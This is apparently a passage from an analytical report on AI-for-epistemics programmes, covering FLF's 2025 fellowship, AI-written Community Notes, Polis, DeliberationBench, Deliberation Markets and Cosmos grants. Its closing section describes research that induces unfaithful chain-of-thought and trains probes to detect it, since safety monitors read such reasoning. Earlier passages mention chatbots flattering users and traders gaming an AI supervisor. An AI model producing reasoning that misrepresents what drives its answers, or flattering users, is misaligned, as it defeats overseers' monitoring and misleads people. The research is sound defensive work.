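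The first two rows cover AI for epistemics in the usual sense. The third adds coordination, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had done two months earlier.

FLF described the format as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator". After an opening workshop, fellows were to discuss possible applications, then draw up roadmaps and build prototypes with advice from experts in related fields. The programme would end with a demo day, where they would present their work to potential funders, including FLF.

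The exploratory stage came from the research side. FLF thought that many people had not yet had the space to take these tools seriously, so it paid them while they looked for a project. Most grant programmes expect applicants to do that work unpaid, before they apply. Exploring left less time for building. A fellow who took four weeks to settle on an idea had eight left, which is enough to make a prototype and show it to a few users, but hardly enough to run an experiment on whether those users reason better. FLF asked for pilots and prototypes in its announcement. OpenAI had given its teams only two weeks more than FLF did, but it told them in advance to try their tools on at least 500 people.

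The fellowship was most clearly an incubator in FLF's offer to keep supporting some projects after the 12 weeks or help their fellows launch organisations. This reduced the risk that fellows whose work FLF liked would have no income when the term ended. FLF could also watch 30 possible founders for three months and learn much more about them than it would from an application form or a five-minute demonstration.

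This arrangement made FLF the fellows' host, adviser, judge and possible investor. Fellows who needed more money had a reason to build what FLF wanted, even if potential users such as government offices or newsrooms didn't want it. Inviting other funders to the demo day helped somewhat, since they could back a project that FLF turned down. But a tool could appeal to all of these funders and still have no regular users.

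### What it cost

FLF's published terms are enough to work out most of the direct cost.

| | If every stipend was at the minimum | If every stipend was at the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend per fellow | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Computing power per fellow | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total per fellow | $30,000 | $55,000 |
| Total for 30 fellows | $900,000 | $1,650,000 |

The real figure should lie between the two totals. It excludes spending on the office, the workshop, the demo day, staff time and any support after October. Over a full year, a stipend would be about $108,000 to $217,000, so the upper end was probably enough to draw some experienced people away from a job for the summer.

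OpenAI spent $1 million on ten teams in 2023. FLF spent a similar amount or somewhat more, but divided it among 30 people. This funded more attempts with less money for each, which makes sense if nobody yet knows which tools are worth building, but less sense if the main obstacle is testing them properly.

The total was also between 1.5% and 2.8% of what FLF had received from FLI by the end of 2024. FLF could have afforded a much larger cohort, but with only two employees at the start of the year, it would have struggled to advise that many fellows.

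### "Decisive in averting existential risk"

FLF opened its announcement by saying that it thought the fellowship, or possibly the whole field (the wording is ambiguous), "could be decisive in averting existential risk". This would be an extraordinary claim about one summer programme, but applied to the field it is close to the argument that Finnveden and Forethought had already made.

Aguirre's views on AI help to explain why FLF would put it so strongly. In the interview with Filan, he said that controlling a system far more intelligent than any human might be impossible even in principle, and compared the task to ten kindergartners trying to control a chief executive they had brought in to solve their problems. FLI wanted developers to pause work on artificial general intelligence, and not to pursue superintelligence without very strong guarantees of its safety. On this view, the outcome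 depends heavily on whether companies and governments can agree to wait, so a tool that made such an agreement easier might matter more than another advance in safety engineering. Someone who expects engineers to solve the technical problem in time has less reason to call reasoning tools decisive.

FLF argued that its case did not depend on how fast AI develops, because how well informed and coordinated people are matters in both a gradual and a sudden transition. Good reasoning would matter in either case, but the usefulness of the tools depends more on speed, because in a sudden transition they would help only if the right people already used them.

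FLF was worried about a small group, "leaders and other decision-makers", but it invited researchers and builders to apply. It promised fellows advice and connections, and the connections may have included some officials or company staff. Even so, the fellowship started with people who could make tools and left them to find users. A programme designed more strictly around the claim might have started with five government offices or AI companies, asked which decisions they found hardest, and sent the fellows to work there.

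Other parts of the design follow from the claim more directly. If the danger is close, a 12-week programme is better than a three-year research grant. If a tool must last until a crisis, somebody has to maintain it, which is a reason to help start organisations. If nobody knows which tool will matter, it makes sense to fund many people and expect most of their projects to fail.

To illustrate that last argument with invented numbers, suppose each of the 30 fellows has an independent 3% chance of starting an organisation that lasts. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. On average the cohort would produce 0.9 lasting organisations at a direct cost of $1.0 million to $1.8 million each, which could satisfy an incubator.

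For the work to be decisive, one of these organisations must also reach the people making a critical decision before they make it, and lead them to choose better. If a lasting organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the whole cohort's chance is about 1 in 1,100. A 1 in 1,100 chance of preventing a catastrophe is cheap at $1.65 million, so FLF could have spent its money well even if it was very unlikely to prevent one. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the case for the fellowship would have to rest on more ordinary benefits. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two figures, so the word "decisive" reflects how much FLF thinks is at stake and gives very little indication of how likely the fellows were to affect it.

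### After the demo day

At least one company, Sylience, came out of the cohort, growing from a project named Chord. In a 2026 comment on Forethought's newsletter, someone replying for FLF wrote that members of the 2025 cohort were taking several projects further, "in several cases with FLF's support". FLF had therefore kept its promise to continue with some of them. Continued funding shows that the funder still likes a project, but it is weaker evidence of its value than new users or money from an investor with no stake in the fellowship.

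According to the same reply, FLF was considering more fellowships but was "currently uncertain". It does not appear to have run a second one. One possible reason is that thirty people can start more projects in a summer than a small foundation can support afterwards, so the lack of a second fellowship need not mean that the first disappointed FLF. The reader who prompted the reply had asked whether FLF would now concentrate on scaling up what it already had.

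FLF's staff also kept working on the subject. Sourbut wrote several of Forethought's 2026 design sketches with Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar, including one in April on coordination tools that favour defence, according to Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page. In December 2025, Sourbut and a colleague, Ben Goldhaber, had proposed a larger plan in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, written in a personal capacity. They called it a full epistemic stack, shared infrastructure that would let people see where a claim came from and what others have said against it.

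The stack has three layers. Suppose a news article reports that using a phone in bed costs teenagers an hour of sleep.

1. Ingestion collects the article, the press release behind it and the original study, and records who produced each one and when.
2. Structure links them. One set of links shows how the authors reached the claim, and might reveal that the figure of an hour applies only to the heaviest users in the study. Another set shows the debate around it, such as a later study that used sleep trackers and found a loss of ten minutes.
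3. Assessment helps a particular reader decide what to believe. A parent might want a short answer, while a school board might want to see only large studies.

Goldhaber and Sourbut wanted to leave judgements of trust to this last layer, because people disagree about what counts as good reasoning. They thought some earlier tools had failed to spread because the tools required users to attach explicit probabilities to everything or to follow rigid rules. Two readers who would never agree about phones and sleep could still use the same record of the evidence and arguments.

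The plan addresses duplicated and lost work, a weakness of any programme that produces many separate prototypes. One fellow's claim checker and another's argument mapper may each process the same study from scratch, then discard most of the results when the user closes the window. With a common format, each tool could save its findings for the other to use.

Language models make the plan feasible because they can trace citations at a scale no group of volunteers could match, but they can also invent sources. Goldhaber and Sourbut replied that other people and models could check every link, so users would rely on the process rather than on any one AI system. They also thought a record that only grows would offer some protection against bad faith, because an attempt to discredit an argument would become another entry next to it. They accepted that bias could return as soon as anyone summarised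 the record.

Their defence has a gap, because they expected that most people would usually leave the tracing of claims to AI assistants. In that case one AI system gathers the evidence and another vouches for it, while the human reads the conclusion. This is still an improvement if the assistants are honest and independent of one another. But it comes close to a future Aguirre had told Filan he feared, in which people hand so many decisions to networks of AI systems that they lose most of their agency.

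Goldhaber and Sourbut thought the biggest challenge was probably getting people to use the infrastructure at all, and said they had a long list of overambitious projects in this field that had achieved little. They did not expect many people to use the layers directly, and hoped instead to feed the results into places where people already look for information, such as Wikipedia, chatbots and Community Notes. Each new tool would then not need to find its own audience, but the plan would depend on the owners of those platforms.

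Goldhaber had left by the time FLF announced its next public programme in 2026, a prize of about $200,000 for AI-assisted investigations built around the same three layers. On 1 October 2026 FLF added a note saying it was still investing in the field.

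## 2025 and after: what the fellowship's projects built and measured

The fellowship's projects included a bot that writes fact checks, a survey of Americans' views on AI, a test of how chatbots change people's minds, and a prediction market that pays for reasons. All four aim to make disagreement useful, but they produced very different amounts of evidence.

### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes is the fact-checking system on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is the best-known use of bridging. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

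X's software finds these notes by trying to predict every rating:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the general level of all ratings.
- *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be.
- *i*ₙ is how helpful people in general find the note.
- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is the viewpoint term, which is positive when the rater's outlook matches the note's slant and negative when they clash.

The software infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, without anyone labelling raters as left-wing or right-wing, and uses the viewpoint term to explain as much of the variation in ratings as it can. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) explains that *i*ₙ then serves as the note's helpfulness score.

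In this example with invented numbers, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, *μ* is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and every rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. A note needs a score of at least 0.4 to appear.

| | Helpful ratings from viewpoint +1 | Helpful ratings from viewpoint −1 | Overall approval | Slant (*f*ₙ) | Score (*i*ₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
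| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For Note A, the formula predicts a rating of 1 from one side (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) and 0 from the other (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5), which matches the actual ratings exactly. Note A would win a simple vote, but only Note B appears. More approval from the side that already likes Note A does not raise its score, because the viewpoint term accounts for that approval.

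The rule measures agreement, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. It hides a true note if one side rejects it, and could show a false note if both sides believe it.

Nathan Young and Robert Gordon built one of the first bots to write notes for this system. Young (2025), in *World's First AI Community Note*, describes how it worked:

1. X sent the bot a post on which enough users had requested a note.
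2. Perplexity, an AI search service, researched the subject and summarised what it found, with citations.
3. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, decided whether the post needed correcting and drafted a note of fewer than 280 characters.
4. The program opened the web page cited in the draft, and Claude checked that the page supported the note.
5. Claude discarded the note if the post was sarcastic, if the correction was minor, or if the note said only that something had not happened.

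Young added the last filter because the bot tended to deny that events had happened based on only a few search results. The bot's instructions include an example about rumours of Donald Trump's death. A good note would say that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August 2025, link to a source, and let readers draw their own conclusion, rather than call the rumours false.

Young says the bot wrote the first AI note that the public approved, and cites a lead engineer at X who gave it the credit. The timing fits, since X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X, cite Young's post as an example of independent work but don't say whose note came first. The claim is plausible, but it rests on Young's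 account and the engineer's statement.

People saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in the first three weeks. Young still called the bot "mediocre" and said X was sending it only a very small fraction of eligible posts.

### Who writes the notes now

Other AI writers soon overtook most of the volunteers. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reported that an AI account had become the top contributor, with 174 helpful notes. It led because it wrote so many notes. Only 15% of its 1,143 notes were rated helpful, compared with 24% for the most productive human, who had 105 helpful notes out of 443. Indicator also found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

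Most of that growth came from X itself. Miller and colleagues reported that X's bot, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that reached the public in June 2026. Outsiders had more trouble getting established. Of the 65 AI accounts that began X's entry test, including X's own, 32 went on to publish notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

The test requires a bot to write 50 trial notes. At least 95% must link to a working web page, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. X then sets a daily quota based on the bot's "hit rate", the share of its notes that people find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A bot with a hit rate of 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish 500. Li and Bakker (2026), an outside team, report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that their bot had a hit rate of about 12% in a field test, higher than about 85% of human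 writers.

The quota limits the demand on raters' time, which is now the main constraint. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before it can appear, and more than half of the undecided notes in June had fewer. The Community Writer, whose notes received 22% of all ratings, saves raters some work by deleting its own weak notes, sometimes after only three ratings.

X trained one of the models behind the Community Writer on notes that people had previously found helpful. This should produce clearer notes, but it also rewards the bot for sounding convincing to people who usually disagree with each other. If the bot becomes very good at that, their approval will be weaker evidence that a note is true.

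It is also unclear how many of the AI notes were on posts that would otherwise have had none. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no human note. Miller and colleagues took this to mean that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. Some of those people might have written a note themselves if the bot had not written one first.

A rough calculation suggests this effect is small. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between 1 September 2025, just before the first AI writer started, and 20 September 2026. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52%, everyone else was producing 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 times as many notes as before. AI notes would then have replaced about a tenth of the earlier output, and nearly all the other AI notes would be additional.

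X has also begun to combine human and AI writers. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's Collaborative Notes, in which an experienced contributor flags a post and a language model drafts a note, then revises it as people rate it and suggest changes. Young had listed writing with user feedback among the next steps for the bot.

### Whether notes reduce sharing

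Notes seem to slow the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues, which found that reposts fell 46% after a note appeared. Another, by Chuai and colleagues, found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete them.

The 46% applies only to future reposts, so delay matters a great deal. Suppose a false post would receive 1,000 reposts without a note.

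| Reposts before the note appears | Reposts still to come | Reposts the note prevents (46%) | Reduction in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 414 | 41% |
| 500 | 500 | 230 | 23% |
| 900 | 100 | 46 | 5% |

AI can write a note within minutes of receiving a post, but posts can take hours to reach a bot. X divides posts into four lists according to how strongly users have signalled that something is wrong. In June 2026 the median post was about ten hours old when it reached the smallest list and about three hours old when it reached the largest. New bots can use only the smallest list until good results gain them access to the others. Their notes therefore tend to arrive late, and so collect fewer ratings. Li and Bakker named this as a disadvantage in their test.

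The Community Writer has access to all four lists. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, and it did not later delete its own, it proposed its note first 60% of the time. Proposing notes earlier probably prevented some sharing, though X's team did not measure how much.

Speed also carries a risk, because draft notes can spread before anyone has approved them. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a crowd in Boston to 2017. The note was never approved, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it. Whether or not a bot wrote that note, bots that propose thousands of drafts create more chances for this to happen.

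Young and Gordon's bot clearly produced output, and 700,000 views are good evidence of use. The evidence of impact is indirect. Notes in general reduce sharing, so this bot's notes probably did too, but nobody has measured their effect separately or tested whether they made readers' beliefs more accurate. The counterfactual impact was probably small, since X had already decided to open the system to AI and now supplies most of the AI notes itself. Young thanked FLF and Jaan Tallinn for funding and doubted the work would have happened without them. That may be true of this bot, but AI-written notes in general would very likely have appeared anyway.

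### Polis 2.0

Community Notes uses disagreement to filter notes, whereas Polis is designed to map it. Polis is open-source software for public consultations, best known for its use in Taiwan, where it helped people discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add their own statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone.

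The votes form a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. The software reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. It then divides the people into groups with *k*-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Organisers can then see which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them.

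Maximilian Kroner Dale, Darshana Narayanan and Colin Megill used a new version of Polis to ask Americans about AI. Megill had already co-written *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov et al., 2023) with researchers at Anthropic. They tested whether Claude could help run Polis conversations and summarise the results.

*Polis 2.0*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, reports that the new survey sampled more than 1,000 people. The sample broadly matched the US population, with slightly too many Democrats and too few people aged 18 to 24. The organisers began with about 150 statements. Participants wrote about 1,000 more, and moderators removed another 300. Participants named privacy and surveillance as their most important concern, followed by regulation, deepfakes and misinformation, job losses, and education.

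Polis sorted the participants into two groups. The larger, with 773 people, included more Democrats and independents and wanted AI regulation of all kinds. The smaller, with 273, was more Republican, more optimistic about AI and somewhat more worried about government overreach. Both groups supported many of the same statements, including one that social media should clearly mark posts made by AI.

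The team also combined many individual statements into longer consensus statements. According to a passage on jobs, some people will lose their jobs to AI, and companies that replace staff should help them retrain or give them fair severance. Each clause includes the number of the statement it is based on, so readers can check the summary against the original.

### How thin the vote table is

The survey collected 87,317 votes. This sounds like a lot, but there were more than a million possible pairs of person and statement.

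| Measure | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Votes per person | 77 |
| People (87,317 ÷ 77) | 1,134 |
| Statements | 1,150 |
| Possible votes (1,134 × 1,150) | 1,304,000 |
| Share of possible votes cast | 7% |
| Votes per statement | 76 |
| Votes per statement from the smaller group | 20 |

About 93% of the table is therefore blank. The last row assumes that both groups voted equally often. If 14 of 20 voters in the smaller group agree with a statement, support in that sample is 70%, but support among similar people across the country could easily be 50% or 90%. So a claim that both groups agree on a statement may be wrong, especially if the statement received fewer votes than average.

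The groups are also based on limited voting data. If everyone had voted on a random 77 of the 1,150 statements, two people would have had only about five in common (77 × 77 ÷ 1,150). Polis can still find broad patterns by combining many such overlaps, but it can't assign each person to a group with much confidence.

Gaps like these are normal for Polis, and the participants in this survey worked unusually hard. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the median conversation had about 33 votes per participant. In conversations with a steady flow of new statements, the median participant voted on 15% of the available statements. People voted on a higher share when the list was short enough to finish.

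Gelauff also found two reasons to be careful with the survey's main results. The first concerns the number of groups. Polis always sorts participants into two to five groups, so it can't show that a population has no real division. It reported exactly two groups in 75% of the conversations Gelauff could check. It also starts each new calculation from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. The two groups in the American survey may be real, but the Polis result is weak evidence that they are.

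The other problem is that people agree with most of what they read on Polis. Of the statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author, 82% had more agreement than disagreement. A survey with over 1,000 statements would therefore probably include many that both groups liked. Evidence of unusual common ground would have to be agreement above this baseline, or agreement on statements that set out a difficult choice.

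Polis can add to this tendency through the way it chooses which statement to show next. For a statement with *S* votes, of which *A* are "agree" and *P* are "pass", it calculates

priority = [(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

where *a* = (*A* + 1)/(*S* + 2), *p* = (*P* + 1)/(*S* + 2), and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last factor favours new statements. After ten votes, *a* is 11/12 if everyone agreed and 1/12 if everyone disagreed. Squaring the ratio of 11 makes the first statement 121 times as likely to appear next as the second, if they separate people equally well. Unpopular statements therefore collect few votes.

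A bug disabled this formula from March 2025 to July 2026, so Polis chose statements roughly at random. The fellowship took place within that period. If the survey also ran then and used the standard software, the bug probably improved it by spreading votes more evenly across statements.

The team presented its findings as slides and offered fuller reports to anyone interested, so the survey counts as output. Its 1,000 participants were recruited, so their participation shows that people can use the software when asked, but not that a government or company used the findings. The team also didn't measure whether taking part made anyone better informed.

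By August 2026 two related platforms, Agora and Finland's Voxit, had stopped using Polis's clustering engine. Gelauff recommended that organisers repeat the analysis themselves once all the votes are in. This would be an easy way to check whether the survey's two groups still appear.

### DeliberationBench

Kroner Dale also worked on DeliberationBench, which addresses Finnveden's problem of how to tell whether a chatbot has changed people's minds for the better. The problem is especially hard for political questions with no agreed answer.

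*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing chatbots with Deliberative Polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, and question experts who disagree with one another, before answering the same survey again. The change in their answers suggests what the public would think if it had time to consider the subject properly.

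Hewitt and colleagues gave three reasons to accept this as a standard. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind about them. Participants also learn facts and hear arguments they would otherwise have missed. Finally, if they change their views, they mostly do so for reasons they recognise and accept, without anyone deceiving them or bypassing their judgement.

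The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, voting rules, climate and energy, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers grouped these into 12 topics and recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each participant gave their views on one topic before and after a conversation with one of six language models. A randomly chosen 75% discussed their topic with the model. The other 25% talked to it about travel, so the researchers could separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice.

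People took the task fairly seriously, sending an average of 6.6 messages over about ten minutes. Of those who discussed their topic with the model, 44% said afterwards that it had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of about 0.9 points on the American policy questions and 1.3 on the chatbot questions. Some of that movement is noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answers twice, but these conversations shifted views significantly more than the travel conversations did.

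The main test compared the direction of these shifts. For instance, if a Deliberative Poll had raised average support for new nuclear plants, the test was whether talking to a model also raised it. Across the proposals, the average shifts after talking to a model were positively related to the shifts in the polls. The probability of a relationship this strong arising by chance was 2% for the policy questions and 1% for the chatbot questions. The shifts after the travel conversations had no clear relationship to those in the polls.

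This is encouraging, and the team had registered its main analysis in advance, which makes a chance result less likely. The result for the travel group is less informative because that group was only a third as large as the other, so a real relationship would have been harder to detect.

Even with a positive relationship, a model could move people in the right direction on most proposals and still mislead them badly on a few. Someone who wanted to manipulate voters might care about only one proposal. Hewitt and colleagues recommended investigating each large difference, especially any that would benefit the company behind the model.

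The experiment also found that chatbot conversations, unlike earlier Deliberative Polls, did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The polls had narrowed the average gap between the parties by 0.31 points, while the gap after the chatbot conversations was essentially unchanged (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion narrowed in the polls but widened by about 0.1 points in the conversations. This widening was not significantly greater than in the travel group, so the study is better evidence that chatbots fail to reduce polarisation than that they increase it.

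One possible explanation is that chatbots flatter their users, while a stranger with opposing views does not. The researchers did not test this. If the explanation is right, a tool that helps individuals learn and reason may do little to bring a divided group together. This matters for programmes such as FLF's, which wanted tools for both purposes.

The six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, had very similar effects on people's views, although participants rated the conversations differently. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most counts. But only about 43 people discussed each of the 12 topics with each model, so a moderate difference between two models could easily have gone unnoticed.

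The benchmark will also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration and other subjects because too much had changed since the last poll, and they expected many of the remaining questions to need new polls soon. Updating the benchmark costs far more than rerunning an ordinary AI test because a Deliberative Poll requires hundreds of participants. The 2025 models from all six companies now have stronger successors or rivals, but the code and data are public, so anyone can repeat the experiment with newer models.

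DeliberationBench is the strongest research output of the four projects, and the only one that randomly assigned people and measured their views before and after. But it measured the impact of ordinary chatbots. The benchmark itself would have an impact if an AI company used it to find and correct a harmful influence, and no company has reported doing so. FLF shares credit for the research with the Institute for Humane Studies, which also supported it, and with the Cosmos Institute and the free-speech group FIRE, which gave a joint grant.

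### Deliberation Markets

A prediction market shows what traders believe but not why. Its price might rest on ten pieces of evidence or on one rumour that ten people have heard. Siddarth Srinivasan's fellowship project, Deliberation Markets, was meant to make traders' reasons part of the market. Earlier in 2025, Srinivasan and three co-authors, including Ezra Karger of ForecastBench, had worked out a theory of how to pay for reasons.

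*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) starts with the danger of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a market puts the chance of a dock strike at 50%, and Aisha and Tom each say 80%. If they used separate evidence, each forecast should multiply the odds by four, and together they should raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. But if both read the same leaked union memo, Tom's forecast adds nothing to Aisha's and the probability should stay at 80%. Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't tell which case applies.

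In the theory, experts report one after another to a supervisor. The supervisor reads each expert's probability and the reason behind it, then updates a single overall probability, which works like a market price. Once the outcome is known, each expert's payment depends on how much their report improved the supervisor's forecast. The payment equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the supervisor's new probability for the actual outcome to the old one.

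| Report | Supervisor's probability | Payment if there is a strike | Payment if there is no strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha cites the memo | 50% → 80% | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| Tom cites the same memo | 80% → 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Tom cites separate evidence instead | 80% → 94% | +0.16 | −1.22 |

Tom is paid only for new information, and loses money if he moves the forecast in the wrong direction. He would still rather send a number alone, because writing a reason takes effort. The supervisor must therefore promise in advance to ignore any number that comes without a reason. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium under this rule, meaning that no expert gains by behaving differently if the others don't. They also showed that sharing reasons makes the group's forecast improve faster and raises the accuracy it can eventually reach.

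The proof assumes that a reason reveals exactly which pieces of evidence an expert has and how they overlap with everyone else's. Real explanations can be vague, mistaken or misleading. A language model could read thousands of them and act as the supervisor, but a trader might then profit by learning which kinds of argument persuade it. The trader would lose money if the argument led to a worse forecast, which limits the problem but does not remove it when the trader cares more about the published price than the payment.

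Deliberation Markets reached the demonstration stage. A demonstration can show that people are able to submit reasons, that a probability moves in response, and that the software can divide the credit, but not that the resulting forecasts are better. Testing that would require running the new market alongside an ordinary one on the same large set of questions and comparing their scores once the outcomes were known.

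The reasons might be valuable even if the forecasts were no more accurate. An official who sees that the probability of a strike rests on one leaked memo can check the memo. This would partly answer Aguirre's complaint that a bare probability seldom changes what anyone does. Researchers could test this by giving officials forecasts with and without reasons and comparing their decisions. The evidence for Deliberation Markets so far is a theory and a working prototype, which is evidence at the level of output.

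### Four smaller examples

Deep Future used AI for scenario planning, in which people imagine several possible futures and ask how well a plan would do in each. Such a tool is hard to score because a scenario can be useful without coming true, so evidence of impact would have to come from the plans people changed after using it.

Epistemic Evals worked on tests of how well AI models support good reasoning. Like DeliberationBench, these tests can help users only if developers or buyers act on the results.

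The Society Library maps public debates by collecting the claims, arguments and evidence on each side, while Sentinel's forecasters watch the news for early signs of a global catastrophe. Both had work and readers before the fellowship, so their total output is a poor measure of what FLF added. The relevant measures would be how many more debates the Society Library could map with AI and how much sooner Sentinel could spot a real threat without raising more false alarms.

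## 2025 and 2026: small grants from the Cosmos Institute and the Foresight Institute

The Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported DeliberationBench through a programme of very small grants. Cosmos, a nonprofit that Brendan McCord launched in 2024, funds and teaches people it calls "philosopher-builders". The two funders mainly worried that a few AI systems would come to control what people see and think. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that also supports work on neurotechnology, longevity and nanotechnology, shares their concern about concentrated power. Its grants are larger and are also meant to reduce existential risk.

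### A million dollars in small pieces

FIRE (2025) announced the programme on 16 May 2025 with a pool of $1 million in cash and computing credits from Prime Intellect, a platform for decentralised AI development. FIRE did not specify the split. Most awards would be fast grants of $1,000 to $10,000, with more for exceptional ideas. Applicants could expect a decision in about three weeks, and recipients would have 90 days to build a working prototype. The programme was for open-source projects, and the best could compete for a place at a symposium in Austin that December.

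FIRE and Cosmos wanted tools that would preserve a range of viewpoints or prompt people to ask new questions. Their examples included an AI that challenges a user's assumptions, an arena where models debate in front of a live audience, and a public ledger that records every answer a model gives so that nobody can secretly change one.

Hundreds of people applied for the first round. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* (2025) lists 27 projects, which the funders chose for clarity of purpose, technical feasibility and commitment to truth-seeking. If no grant exceeded the usual $10,000 ceiling, the projects received at most $270,000 in cash, just over a quarter of the pool.

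Later announcements combined these grants with others. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* names 24 people working on 20 projects, some of which were on Cosmos's general track. The first 14 projects are listed alphabetically, and the last six start again at A. This break matches the tracks Cosmos later gave for four of the projects, so one track probably had 14 projects and the other six. In 2026 Cosmos announced its largest group yet, with 80 projects on three tracks.

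| Group | Truth-seeking projects, with FIRE | Other projects | Most cash for truth-seeking at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort, August 2025 | 27 | None | $270,000 |
| Second cohort | 14 (probable) | 6 general (probable) | $140,000 |
| 2026 group | 33 | 40 on human autonomy, 7 from an Oxford seminar | $330,000 |
| Total | 74 | 53 | $740,000 |

Before the third round opened, Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* still listed the truth-seeking pool as $1 million, so all three rounds probably drew on the same money. Even if every project received $10,000, at least $260,000 would have remained for computing credits, larger awards and later rounds.

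### What the grantees built

Brandon Duderstadt's TLM-1, from the first cohort, is a language model that learns to predict both a document's contents and the year it dates from. Duderstadt trained it on American English from 1990 to 2019. It can detect changes in a word's meaning, such as the shift of "cell" from biology towards technology, and a reader could use such a model to avoid misreading an old text. The main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted Duderstadt's paper in 2026, which is a good result for a grant of this size.

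Thought Refractor, from the second cohort, turns a text into flowcharts, comparison tables, timelines and other diagrams. If an essay gives three reasons for a policy, a diagram might make it obvious that two of them depend on the same assumption. Its developer, Cheng-Wei Hu, used the idea to found a company, Wondering, whose learning app reached number two on Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products. The ranking shows interest in the app but is little evidence of whether people kept using it or understood arguments better.

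Other grantees presented their work at a demo day in 2026, which the funder describes in Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more*. One truth-seeking project, Consider, comes from a bioethics laboratory at the University of Oxford and is for subjects that people are afraid to discuss even with those who might agree with them. A session has five stages:

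1. The user picks a topic and states an opinion.
2. The model asks questions until the two have agreed on a summary of that opinion.
3. The user chooses how disagreeable the model should be.
4. The model argues the opposite side for ten minutes.
5. The user receives feedback on their moral beliefs and on where they and the model agreed.

The team held a seminar with 16 people, including experts in philosophy, computer science, political science and psychology. Even the experts instinctively tried to beat the model in argument when they were supposed to be reflecting on their own views, which is useful to know when designing an AI opponent. The seminar also discussed whether meeting disagreement leads people to revise their beliefs. Consider is well suited to testing this. Repeating the DeliberationBench experiment with Consider at several levels of disagreeableness would show whether an AI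 opponent that doesn't flatter can bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, which ordinary chatbots failed to do.

Giovanni Occhipinti's truth-seeking project studies reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer. Safety monitors often read those steps for signs of trouble, but the steps may be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect what drove the answer. Occhipinti designed prompts to make a model reason unfaithfully, had a second model label each case, and recorded the first model's internal activity. A small classifier called a probe then learned to tell faithful from unfaithful reasoning from that activity alone.

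The probes were more than 90% accurate. Occhipinti also adjusted the model's internal activity directly, which restored readable reasoning in up to 46% of cases. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation. However, 90% accuracy may be too low for a practical monitor if unfaithful reasoning is rare. If it occurs in 50 of every 1,000 answers, and the probe classifies 90% of both faithful and unfaithful answers correctly, the probe will catch 45 of the 50 but also flag 95 of the 950 faithful answers. About a third of its warnings (45 of 140) will be correct.

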